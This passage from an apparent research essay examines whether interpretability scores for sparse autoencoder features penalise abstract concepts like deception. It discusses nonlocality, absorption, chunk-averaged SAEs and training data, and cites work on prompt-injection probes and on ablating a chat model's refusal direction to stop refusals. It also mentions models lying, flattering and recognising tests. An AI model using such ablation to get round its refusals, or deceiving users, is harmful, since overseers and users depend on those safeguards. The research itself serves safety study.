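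Neither figure separates abstract neurons from concrete ones. Cammarata groups neurons by how many jobs they have, and a job can be as narrow as a spelling or as broad as an idea. If neurons for abstract concepts are rare, all of them could be in the group that nobody understands without affecting the 90%. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Abstract neurons could also be among the well-understood majority. The totals fit either case, so we can't tell from them whether the judging was fair to abstract neurons.

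Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their output, which at least avoids one source of unfairness. The automated description of their "John" neuron does not mention John, the word that the neuron promotes. Similarly, a neuron whose inputs share only a relation could look incoherent when judged by its top passages but clear when judged by its effect on the output.

The neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose in Part 2 to detect harmful text generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Whether a passage is harmful often depends on more than its words, so this result suggests that written descriptions can help find neurons for a fairly abstract concept. But Shone and Dunlap were already looking for that concept, so the result doesn't show that ranking all the neurons by explanation score would have found the same ones.

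## Measuring how abstract a feature is

A direct test for bias would take many real features and check whether the more abstract ones score lower than equally accurate concrete ones. This requires a measure of how abstract each feature is that doesn't depend on the monosemanticity score (MS). If features are classed as abstract because their MS is low, as in Grandien and colleagues' study of hierarchies, then abstract features score low by definition and the test would always find bias.

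The same problem arises when one judge both classifies a feature and scores its interpretability. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label each feature low-level, high-level or undiscernible from its activating contexts, and to rate its interpretability from 1 to 5. Zeng and colleagues also get the type and the score from a single prompt. If missing context leads GPT-4o to label a deception feature undiscernible, the feature drops out of the high-level group, and that group's average score covers only the features GPT-4o could interpret. Comparing the high-level and low-level groups would then understate any bias against abstract features. Shi and colleagues found that people sorted 100 features in almost the same proportions as GPT-4o, but those people read the same excerpts, so any missing context was missing for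 them too.

Ratings of words, such as those of Brysbaert and colleagues, are independent of any score. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) calculates abstraction from a noun's depth $T$ in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree with "entity" at the top and 19 levels in all:

$$\text{abstraction} = 1 - \frac{T-1}{18}$$

"Entity" gets 1, a noun on the tenth level gets 0.5, and a noun on the lowest level gets 0. This score measures only generality. It also applies to words, so someone has to describe a feature in words before it can be rated. A wrong description would distort both the abstractness rating and the explanation score, so the errors in the two would be correlated.

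Other measures use only the tokens that activate a feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) takes a feature's top 20 tokens and calculates, among other things, the share that are versions of the same word. By its criteria, 1.48% of the features in GPT-2 Small are single-token features. This identifies the most concrete features but doesn't show how abstract the other 98.5% are.

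### Feature Nonlocality

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes Feature Nonlocality, which estimates how many tokens of the text a feature's activation depends on. The measure needs neither labels nor a language model as judge.

Suppose a feature has activation $z$ at position $T$ in a text. Each token up to and including that position entered the model as a vector, its embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $\mathbf{x}_t$ describes how the activation would respond to a slight change in that embedding. Its squared length is the token's influence:

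$$J(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\|^2$$

Dividing each influence by the total turns them into shares that add up to 1, and the nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

$$p(t) = \frac{J(t)}{\sum_{s} J(s)} \qquad H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

If all the influence comes from one token, its share is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the nonlocality is 0 bits. If 16 tokens have equal influence, each has a share of 1/16, whose logarithm is −4, so the nonlocality is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits. A feature that gets half its influence from one token and the other half equally from 16 others has a nonlocality of 3 bits. Raising 2 to the power of $H$ gives an effective number of tokens, which is 8 in the last example.

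Lin and colleagues usually average $H$ over a feature's 32 strongest activations, with a window of 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits. Nonlocality depends on the tokens that made a feature active, whereas token distribution entropy depends on the tokens where it is active. Even a lie detector that is active only on full stops could therefore have a high nonlocality.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for people named Robert has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, or about two tokens. A feature for relative clauses has 3.1 bits, or about nine tokens, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits, or more than thirty tokens. For these three features, the ordering seems to match how abstract the concepts are.

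If nonlocality is a property of the feature itself, it shouldn't change much with the texts used to measure it. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality separately on encyclopedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of these corpora, where 1 means the features are in the same order.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
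|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The order is fairly stable in Gemma and Qwen but much less so in Llama. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, since each value comes from at most 60 activations. Lin and colleagues estimated that noise alone would limit the correlation in Llama's middle layer to 0.76. Relative to that limit, the agreement is still only 0.53, so a feature's rank in that model depends a good deal on the corpus. The 2,000 features had to be active often enough on all three corpora, so these figures may not hold for features like deception, which may rarely be active on Python code.

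Nonlocality also rises through roughly the first half of a model's layers and then levels off, so values from different layers can't be pooled without adjustment.

### Inserting trigger words and paraphrasing

To check that nonlocality is related to abstraction, Lin and colleagues used two tests from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Ma, Liang and colleagues studied whether SAE features that seem to represent reasoning are really responding to words such as "wait" and "therefore".

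Ma and colleagues compared how strongly features activate on reasoning text, such as worked solutions, with how strongly they activate on general web text. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest difference. Then they took the words and short phrases that most strongly activated each feature, inserted a few of them into text without reasoning, and measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the change in the feature's average activation divided by the standard deviation. If inserting "wait" raises a feature's average from 2 to 6 and the standard deviation is 4, $d$ is 1.

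They tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response. A $d$ of at least 0.8 makes a feature token-driven, 0.5 to 0.8 partially token-driven, and 0.2 to 0.5 weakly token-driven. Features with a $d$ below 0.2 or a statistically insignificant response count as context-dependent. Across 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features were at least weakly token-driven.

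Ma and colleagues then put 248 context-dependent features through a harder test. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting and wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most strongly. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted against it if the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had found three counterexamples of each kind. Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

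They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation spread over many directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that were below $\lambda/2$.

Suppose the cue and the variation each have a total strength of 1, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the variation covers four directions, each has a typical strength of 0.5, and about half of the variation's energy (the sum of squared strengths) survives. If it covers 100 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.1, and about 1% survives. The SAE then keeps the cue and loses nearly all of the variation, even though its dictionary contains all the right directions. On this account, a feature labelled "reasoning"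 may get a low monosemanticity score because it is a poor detector of reasoning.

The result of none in 248 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for counterexamples shows that they exist but not how common they are. Even if a feature is right on 95% of texts, a capable model that knows which phrases activate it may well find three false positives and three false negatives. Ma and colleagues didn't run the same search on features for concrete concepts, such as dogs, so it is unclear how many of those would pass. They also cut their texts to 64 tokens, which may hide features that track longer arguments. They limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many.

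The word-insertion test would need care with deception, because adding "lied" to a recipe can turn it into a text that reports a lie, and a feature for reported lies should activate on that text. Ma and colleagues' strict definition of a reasoning feature suits the claim that a feature tracks reasoning itself. A less strict definition is enough for a weaker claim, such as that the feature helps to find reasoning text.

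### How closely nonlocality agrees with the tests

Lin and colleagues repeated the word-insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, and got nearly the same class sizes as Ma and colleagues. They then compared the results with nonlocality in four layers.

| Layer | Rank correlation with response to inserted words | AUC | Mean nonlocality, token-driven | Mean nonlocality, context-dependent |
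|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.81 | 4.03 | 4.57 |
| 11 | −0.42 | 0.77 | 4.13 | 4.59 |
| 12 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| 19 | −0.39 | 0.73 | 4.38 | 4.68 |

The correlations are negative, as expected if features that depend on more of the text are harder to activate with a few words. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen context-dependent feature has a higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC leaves out features in the two middle classes, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

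For paraphrases, Lin and colleagues replaced the search for counterexamples with a graded score. They measured how much of a feature's activation remained after a paraphrase and subtracted how much remained after they shuffled the words. If 80% remains after the paraphrase and 30% after the shuffle, the score is 0.5. A feature that only needs certain words to be present should score around zero or lower, because shuffling keeps all the words. The rank correlation between this score and nonlocality was 0.27 across 96 features.

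These correlations are modest. When squared, they show that one ranking accounts for 15% to 21% of the variation in the other for word insertion, and 7% for paraphrase. The gap between the class means is also small. In layer 19, token-driven features average about 21 effective tokens and context-dependent ones about 26. All these features had already passed a filter for reasoning text, though, and correlations tend to be weaker within such a narrow group than across a whole dictionary.

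The gradient and word-insertion tests agree, but they are not fully independent, because both largely measure dependence on a few tokens. If a feature's gradient falls almost entirely on one token, that token can probably activate the feature. The gradient test agrees less with paraphrasing, which comes closer to testing whether a feature follows meaning.

### What nonlocality misses

Nonlocality measures how widely a feature draws on the text, so it is a reasonable proxy for context dependence, but not for generality or for relations. An animal detector that is active on the word "whale" may need only that word, so its nonlocality can be close to 0 however many species it covers. A feature for texts about dog breeding may draw on fifty tokens, even though dogs are concrete.

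A feature that detects a long-range relation can still have low nonlocality, because entropy does not depend on distance. A feature that recognises the lie about the posted cheque from two equally influential words, "posted" and, a hundred tokens earlier, "drawer", has a nonlocality of 1 bit, the same as a feature that needs two neighbouring words. A feature active only on the first token of a prompt has exactly 0 bits, because it has no earlier tokens to depend on. Most of the jailbreak-defence features that Lin and colleagues examined were of this kind.

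Their supplement lists automatically written descriptions of features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and several fit poorly with the idea that nonlocality measures abstractness.

| Description, shortened | Nonlocality (bits) |
|---|---|
| The name "Robert" | 1.00 |
| Conditional language about possible outcomes | 1.44 |
| The concept of "best" or "optimal" | 1.53 |
| Specific individuals or names (two features) | 3.62 and 4.76 |
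| Conditional language and uncertainty | 5.09 |
| Medical procedures and their effectiveness | 5.30 |

The two features for conditional language have almost the same description but differ by more than 3.5 bits. "Best" is abstract and relational, yet its feature is close to the one for "Robert". A feature for names, which are hardly abstract, is near the top.

Lin and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Two features may both be described as "beauty", with one active on the word itself and the other on a scene that the text presents as beautiful. The second has to draw on a longer passage, so nonlocality correctly separates the two features where their descriptions do not. This is a reason to use nonlocality to measure how a feature detects its concept, but not how abstract the concept is, because beauty is equally abstract in both cases.

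### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared monosemanticity scores for abstract and concrete features of equal accuracy. The design isn't complicated.

1. Choose a few hundred concepts, from dogs and phone numbers to promises and deception, and label long texts for each. Before calculating any scores, have people rate how general and how relational each concept is.
2. For each concept, find the feature that detects it best, and record its hit rate and false-alarm rate on texts that played no part in choosing it.
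3. Match each abstract concept's feature with a concrete concept's feature that has similar rates, comes from the same layer of the same SAE, and is active about as often.
4. Calculate every monosemanticity score for both features with identical settings.
5. Regress each score on the measures of abstractness, keeping accuracy in the equation to absorb any mismatch that remains.

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{generality} + \beta_2\,\text{relationality} + \beta_3\,\text{nonlocality} + \gamma\,\text{accuracy} + \text{error}$$

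A negative $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ or $\beta_3$ would be bias as defined earlier, and which coefficient is negative would show which sense of "abstract" the score penalises. For similarity scores, $\beta_1$ should be negative because of the arithmetic of averaging. For explanation scores based on short excerpts, $\beta_3$ is the most likely to be negative. If missing context is the cause, $\beta_3$ should shrink towards 0 when the same features are scored using longer excerpts. This design also makes word ratings usable, because the label comes from the dataset rather than from a written description that may be wrong.

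The number of features needed is manageable. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), explanation scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16 from one feature to the next. With that spread, about 160 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05. (The calculation assumes that matching doesn't make the two scores in a pair any more alike. If it does, fewer pairs would be enough.)

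Many labelled-concept scores are functions of accuracy. If the score and the accuracy used for matching came from the same labels, matching would remove the bias along with every other difference in the scores. The accuracy therefore has to come from better labels, such as card-game records, while the score uses the ordinary, disputed labels.

Several other things affect scores and could pass for abstractness.

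- *FADE*, a 2025 study of feature descriptions, found layer 12 the hardest to interpret among those it tested in Gemma 2 2B. In that model, average nonlocality levels off at around layers 13 to 16. Pooling early and middle layers could therefore make nonlocality look harmful when the layer is the cause.
- As its full title states, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the pipeline dominate the variance in explanation scores. Zhang and Wang likewise note that such evidence depends on the explainer, the judge, the test data and how finely one divides concepts.
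- Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific at weaker activations, so both members of a pair need examples from the same part of their activation range.

Cleaning the data could also remove the features under study. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) kept a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. This filter and a required minimum number of examples together excluded 79% of the features in their largest SAEs. They acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features. A deception feature that depends on a fact from three pages earlier would be among the first removed.

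Matching may also fail because there are too few accurate abstract features to match, if Ma and colleagues are right about reasoning and the same holds for deception. Researchers could then build perfect detectors from the labels, as Grandien and colleagues did with ImageNet. A detector for deception would be active on every deceptive text and on no other. Using these detectors would test the scores without depending on what any SAE has learned.

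### The nearest existing results

Lin and colleagues' supplement compares nonlocality with two ways of selecting reasoning features. Nonlocality has a rank correlation of −0.21 with a score based on reasoning vocabulary. Features at least 100 times as active on reasoning text as on ordinary chat have an average nonlocality of 5.56 bits, against 5.05 for the whole dictionary. The supplement doesn't correlate nonlocality with explanation scores, and it includes written descriptions of features only as illustrations.

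The closest thing to the missing experiment is in Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE gives each feature a memory. If $a_t$ is a feature's activation at the current token, its state is

$$h_t = \lambda\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns separately for each feature (unrelated to the sparsity penalty above). When $\lambda$ is 0, the feature keeps nothing from earlier tokens, and when it is 0.99, the feature's state takes about 69 tokens to fade by half. Luo and colleagues call the top 1% of features by $\lambda$ slow and the bottom half fast. Fast features tend to respond to letters, word pieces and grammatical patterns, while slow ones tend to respond to the broad subject of a passage. A classifier that read only the slowest features could identify the subject of exam questions almost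 as well as one that read features Luo and colleagues chose using the subject labels.

The explanation scores differ by about 0.1.

| Model | Fast features | Slow features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.79 |

A bias against context-dependent features would produce this pattern, and it appears in both models. But nobody matched the two groups on accuracy, so the slow features may be worse detectors. The test also used the activation $a_t$ at each token and ignored the state $h_t$, where the context accumulates. Luo and colleagues describe a mismatch between persistent features and an evaluation built around single tokens. The gap therefore shows that the usual test suits fast features better, but not how much of the gap comes from bias.

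Results from another design point towards a smaller penalty. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* trains a fifth of its features to stay similar from one token to the next, which encourages them to represent meaning and context. Its SAEs represented the subject of a text much better than ordinary SAEs, but their explanations scored about as well. Their average score on Pythia was 0.81, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for two ordinary SAEs, and all three scored 0.83 on Gemma. Luo and colleagues scored these features and the rest separately in such an SAE and found a difference of only 0.01 to 0.02. But the two groups also didn't differ clearly in how long their signals lasted, so the small gap in scores may only mean that the groups were similar.

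Tian and colleagues' own measure could help with the matching. They have a language model write new texts like those that activate a feature, without using a written explanation of the feature, and count how many activate it. This sensitivity correlates at only 0.24 with explanation scores. Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. Other features had high sensitivity but low explanation scores, and these looked interpretable when Tian and colleagues inspected them. They attribute such cases mainly to noise in the scoring, but bias would produce them too. If the scoring is biased against context-dependent features, this group should have unusually high nonlocality, whereas noise should affect concrete and abstract features alike.

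That check would take fairly little compute. Lin and colleagues measured nonlocality for a full dictionary in seven to eight hours on four high-end graphics cards, and they have published their code. The check still wouldn't replace the matched experiment, because sensitivity covers a feature's hits but not its false alarms. Counting false alarms requires texts that people have labelled for deception or intent, and the labelling is the expensive part.

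## Whether sparse autoencoders learn abstract features at all

A researcher who finds no deception feature with a high monosemanticity score can't tell from this alone whether the score undervalued the feature or the SAE never learned it. Several recent studies help distinguish these explanations by training SAEs in different ways and comparing which concepts each one learns.

### Reconstructing one token at a time

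A standard SAE reconstructs the activations at each token separately, using only a few features at a time. Training therefore favours features that reduce reconstruction error the most at individual tokens.

In an invented example, a dishonest passage has 100 tokens, each a different word. Each token's activations combine four components at right angles to one another, which represent the word itself, one of ten equally common grammatical roles, the topic and the dishonesty. A feature that captures one component reduces the error by the square of that component's strength. The table also shows what happens if an SAE instead reconstructs the average of all 100 tokens' activations.

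| Component | Strength at a token | Error removed | Strength in the average | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| One grammatical role | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Topic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dishonesty throughout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dishonesty at two tokens only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If only two features can be active, the per-token SAE uses them to represent the word and its grammatical role, while the SAE that reconstructs the average over the passage uses them to represent the topic and the dishonesty. But averaging helps only if the dishonesty is present throughout the passage. A lie told in two tokens contributes very little to the average, so representing it reduces reconstruction error less than representing even a single word does.

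Real SAEs allow more active features, typically between 20 and 128 in the studies below, but the same pressure applies. Reconstruction quality is also a poor warning sign, because ignoring the dishonesty in the example would leave less than 2% of the total error. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* argues that this way of training biases SAEs towards shallow patterns, such as sentence endings or "The" at the start of a sentence, even where the model represents something richer.

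### Absorption

The sparsity penalty also favours general features that stay off for some examples of their concept. Every text about insurance fraud is also about deception, so in an ideal SAE both features would be active on it. Suppose their directions are at right angles and have length 1. If both features are active with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature of length 1 that points midway between the two directions reconstructs the activations equally well with strength √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a fraud feature that also carries the deception direction, and a deception feature that is off for insurance fraud.

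Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and reproduced it in a toy SAE. One concept was present in 25% of the inputs and three others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned a clean feature for each. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one. The common concept's feature stopped activating when both were present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing that concept.

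Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, where one SAE feature seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. When the researchers removed this part of its direction, the "short" feature no longer affected the model's spelling answer.

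Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. It was more common in SAEs with fewer features active at once and in those with more features overall, so enlarging the dictionary does not fix it. They warn that absorption matters most for researchers who need a feature to track every instance of a behaviour such as deception.

A general feature can also disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A monosemanticity measure can't be biased against a missing feature, because it only scores features the autoencoder has learned.

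The first-letter task in SAEBench measures absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues extended it to detect partial absorption and cases where several specific features together replace the general one. Spelling works well for this test because nobody disputes which letter a word starts with. But absorption rates for spelling don't show how often a deception feature fails to fire because a feature for fraud, bluffing or forgery fires instead.

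Absorption affects the three families of scores differently. A labelled-concept score rightly falls, because the feature misses real cases. An explanation score may not change much, since randomly chosen inactive excerpts will seldom include the missing cases. MS can rise slightly. The perfect animal detector described earlier scored 0.35 with ten species, and if a separate dog feature absorbed the dogs, it would score 0.356 with the remaining nine. So absorption can't explain why general features get low similarity scores.

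### Averaging over chunks of text

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Token Scale*, 2026) tested whether averaging gives an SAE more abstract features. They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model, using the same one billion tokens of text for each. Each SAE had 65,536 features and was allowed an average of 128 active features.

Two of the designs, BatchTopK and a Temporal SAE, reconstruct single tokens. BatchTopK is a standard design, while the Temporal SAE trains some features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. The other three designs average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately, so a shared subject helps the prediction more than particular words do. Joint-Chunk does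 both.

Wang and colleagues measured how many features were abstract in a random sample of 1,000 from each SAE. For each feature, they gave a language model ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept based on meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, could explain the pattern. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK features. With samples of 1,000, chance could account for only a few points of that gap.

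This is strong evidence that the usual training leaves out concepts that the model represents, because the model and the text were the same in both cases. However, "high-level" is a looser term than "abstract" as used here. A feature for passages about dog breeding could count as high-level even though dogs are concrete, and a deception feature might not if the ten passages didn't show why the statements in them were lies.

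The other measure, an interpretability score, is a form of the detection test described earlier, with four active and four inactive passages of 128 tokens. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that the judge accepts and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones that it rejects, the feature's score is

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

and the SAE's score is the average over 1,000 features, multiplied by 100. This formula is harsher than balanced accuracy when one of the two shares is low. The lie detector whose excerpts hid three of four lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.625, but here it would get 0.40.

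The two measures appear to rank the methods in much the same way. Cross-Chunk had better explanations than either per-token SAE. Wang and colleagues also trained three more versions of Joint-Chunk, with high-level fractions between 29.5% and 34.4%. The version with the highest fraction also had the highest interpretability score. If the score penalised high-level features heavily, the SAEs with more of them should have scored lower.

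But the explainer was instructed to look for a topic, style, intent or similar pattern across the whole passage, not a trigger token, and this may have biased the score against single-token features. For a feature active only on "wait", the explainer would have to describe the surrounding text, and that description would probably fit new passages badly. In Luo and colleagues' test, which was built around single tokens, the features that carry context scored about 0.1 lower than the others. How abstract features compare with others seems to depend partly on whether the test focuses on words or passages.

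### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Wang and colleagues also looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking, though it has none of the usual cue words, such as "wait". "Please wait by the entrance" contains that word but isn't backtracking.

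A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind of reasoning. The researchers used 400 to choose the best feature from each SAE and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed it. Then they had the test passages rewritten twice, once with the reasoning but without the cue words, and once with the cue words but without the reasoning.

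Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while both per-token SAEs detected less than 5%. The Temporal SAE had the best average across the five kinds of reasoning on the original passages, so good results on those passages did not predict whether a feature would work without the cue words.

Wang and colleagues also averaged the results from the two rewrites, the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. A feature that is never active would score 50%, since it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only one. Over all five kinds of reasoning, the features chosen from BatchTopK scored 46.6% and those from the Temporal SAE 25.9%, both worse than a feature that is never active. The three further versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better but still far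 from reliable.

The test was harder for the per-token SAEs because the rewriting removed from the cue-free passages the words that most activated their features, and added such words to the cue-only ones. Nobody did the same for phrases that the Mean-Chunk feature might depend on. Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples, which none of their 248 candidate reasoning features survived, would be a stricter test of the Mean-Chunk feature.

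Wang and colleagues also tested whether the per-token SAEs were at a disadvantage only because their features were read one token at a time. They averaged the per-token features over 128-token chunks and set new thresholds. BatchTopK then correctly ignored 24 percentage points more of the cue-only backtracking passages, but it also detected 31 points fewer of the originals. The change made the feature flag fewer passages of both kinds, without clearly improving its ability to recognise backtracking.

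The 66% shows that this layer of the model carries information about backtracking that a single feature can pick up without the usual words. When a per-token SAE lacks such a feature, it has missed information that the model had, so a low score for its "backtracking" feature is deserved and isn't evidence of bias in the measure.

### Features that last longer than a word

Three other designs also push SAEs towards information that lasts, and each has turned up something relevant to safety.

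The Temporal SAE learns partly by comparing neighbouring tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* also tested a version that compared each token with a random earlier one instead. With this change, a classifier using five features got 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. When the number of features is fixed, capturing more information about context can mean losing information about grammar.

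The paper also used a Temporal SAE to study a dataset of chatbot answers that people had preferred or rejected. Features more active on rejected answers included "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions", both of which are topics related to harm. None of the features the paper names concerns intent or honesty, although it lists a speaker's intent among the high-level factors of language that such features should capture.

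*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes an SAE trained to reconstruct the average of a model's activations over a whole conversation turn. In one example, a chatbot answered that 95 is the largest number under 100 written without a 9, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature described as confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts, while the per-token SAE's leading features covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. The turn-averaged feature is closer to one for lying, because recognising a false statement is part of recognising a lie, but a model that makes an honest mistake isn't lying.

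Der and colleagues' main result is a warning about how people compare SAEs. They gave a judge model descriptions of the features active in a turn, then asked it to pick the right turn out of ten and, in a separate task, to choose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely.

| Task | Per-token SAE | Turn-averaged SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right turn out of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
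| Share of comparisons won for completeness | 67.0% | 87.9% |

For the per-token SAE, these figures use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the turn. Rare words make a turn easy to identify, so the first task favours features for words, while the second favours features for tone, purpose and subject. The results also depended on the judge's set-up. When the researchers wrote the opening of the judge's answer, the turn-averaged SAE's lead disappeared with one judge model and grew with another.

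Der and colleagues then looked for features that were more active when they had told the model to be evil, to make things up or to flatter the user. Both kinds of SAE had relevant candidate features. The turn-averaged SAE had one for the evil persona that was described as asserting false statements as if they were true. The per-token SAE's top feature for making things up was described as responding to words in fabricated factual stories. So per-token training doesn't rule out features for a model's conduct. The lists were noisy, though. The turn-averaged SAE's top feature for making things up was described as the assistant declining to make predictions.

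In the Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, each feature has its own memory length. Its most relevant result concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on records of agents at work and trained a classifier to tell from its activations whether the text just read contained an injection. They then applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with short-memory features, but it kept more of the signal with the slow features, which have the longest memories. Changing the activations along slow-feature directions also had the largest effect on whether the model said that an injection had occurred.

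An injection involves somebody's harmful intent, but the classifier only had to learn that a malicious instruction had appeared. No single feature represented the attacker's aim. The slow features also became active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features were more active on nouns. Someone skimming the tokens where a slow feature is active might see mostly commas and "and", and dismiss the feature.

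### What the SAE reads in training

An SAE can only learn features for what happens in its training text. Most SAEs for language models are trained on web pages and similar documents, where the model processes other people's writing. But models refuse requests, mislead users or notice that they are being tested mainly in conversations and agent tasks.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with refusal. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and shown that removing it stops the model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had the same settings, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens, but one was trained on web text and the other on chatbot conversations.

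A single feature from the conversation SAE reproduced the refusal direction better than 32 features from the web-text SAE. It was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the web-text SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general. Removing the conversation feature's direction from the model was much more effective at stopping refusals than removing the web-text feature's direction.

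The usual quality measure barely reflected this. On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the conversation SAE explained 81%. Training data also mattered more than which version of the model the SAE was trained on. The base model had no chat training, yet an SAE trained on its activations from conversations reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text.

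Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a feature for them. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that an SAE is more likely to have a feature for a concept that occurs more often in the training text. The Kissane study is limited to one small model, one older SAE design and one SAE per dataset.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using general text, and then applied it to the chat version. The feature that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. A combination of 64 such features reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction. Removing this combined direction still cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing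 the refusal direction itself.

On this account the web-text SAE had most of what it needed, but spread over dozens of features. Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mainly changes when existing features become active. Only 5 of the 64 features were also among the 64 that reacted most to harmful requests in the base model. For monosemanticity scores, a scattered concept is nearly as bad as a missing one, because every score rates features one at a time and none of the 64 is a good refusal detector. A low score for each of them as a refusal feature would be correct. (The refusal direction may also be a mixture itself, of noticing harm and preparing to decline, for example, in which case no single feature ought to match it.)

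Deception and evaluation awareness are probably harder for an SAE to learn than refusal. Chat logs contain many refusals but presumably few cases where a model knowingly misleads someone, and fewer where it recognises a test. Training on ordinary conversations instead of web text may therefore not be enough. Researchers could add examples of the behaviour to the training text. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding text about biological weapons gave an SAE more features on that subject.

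### How much of the apparent bias this explains

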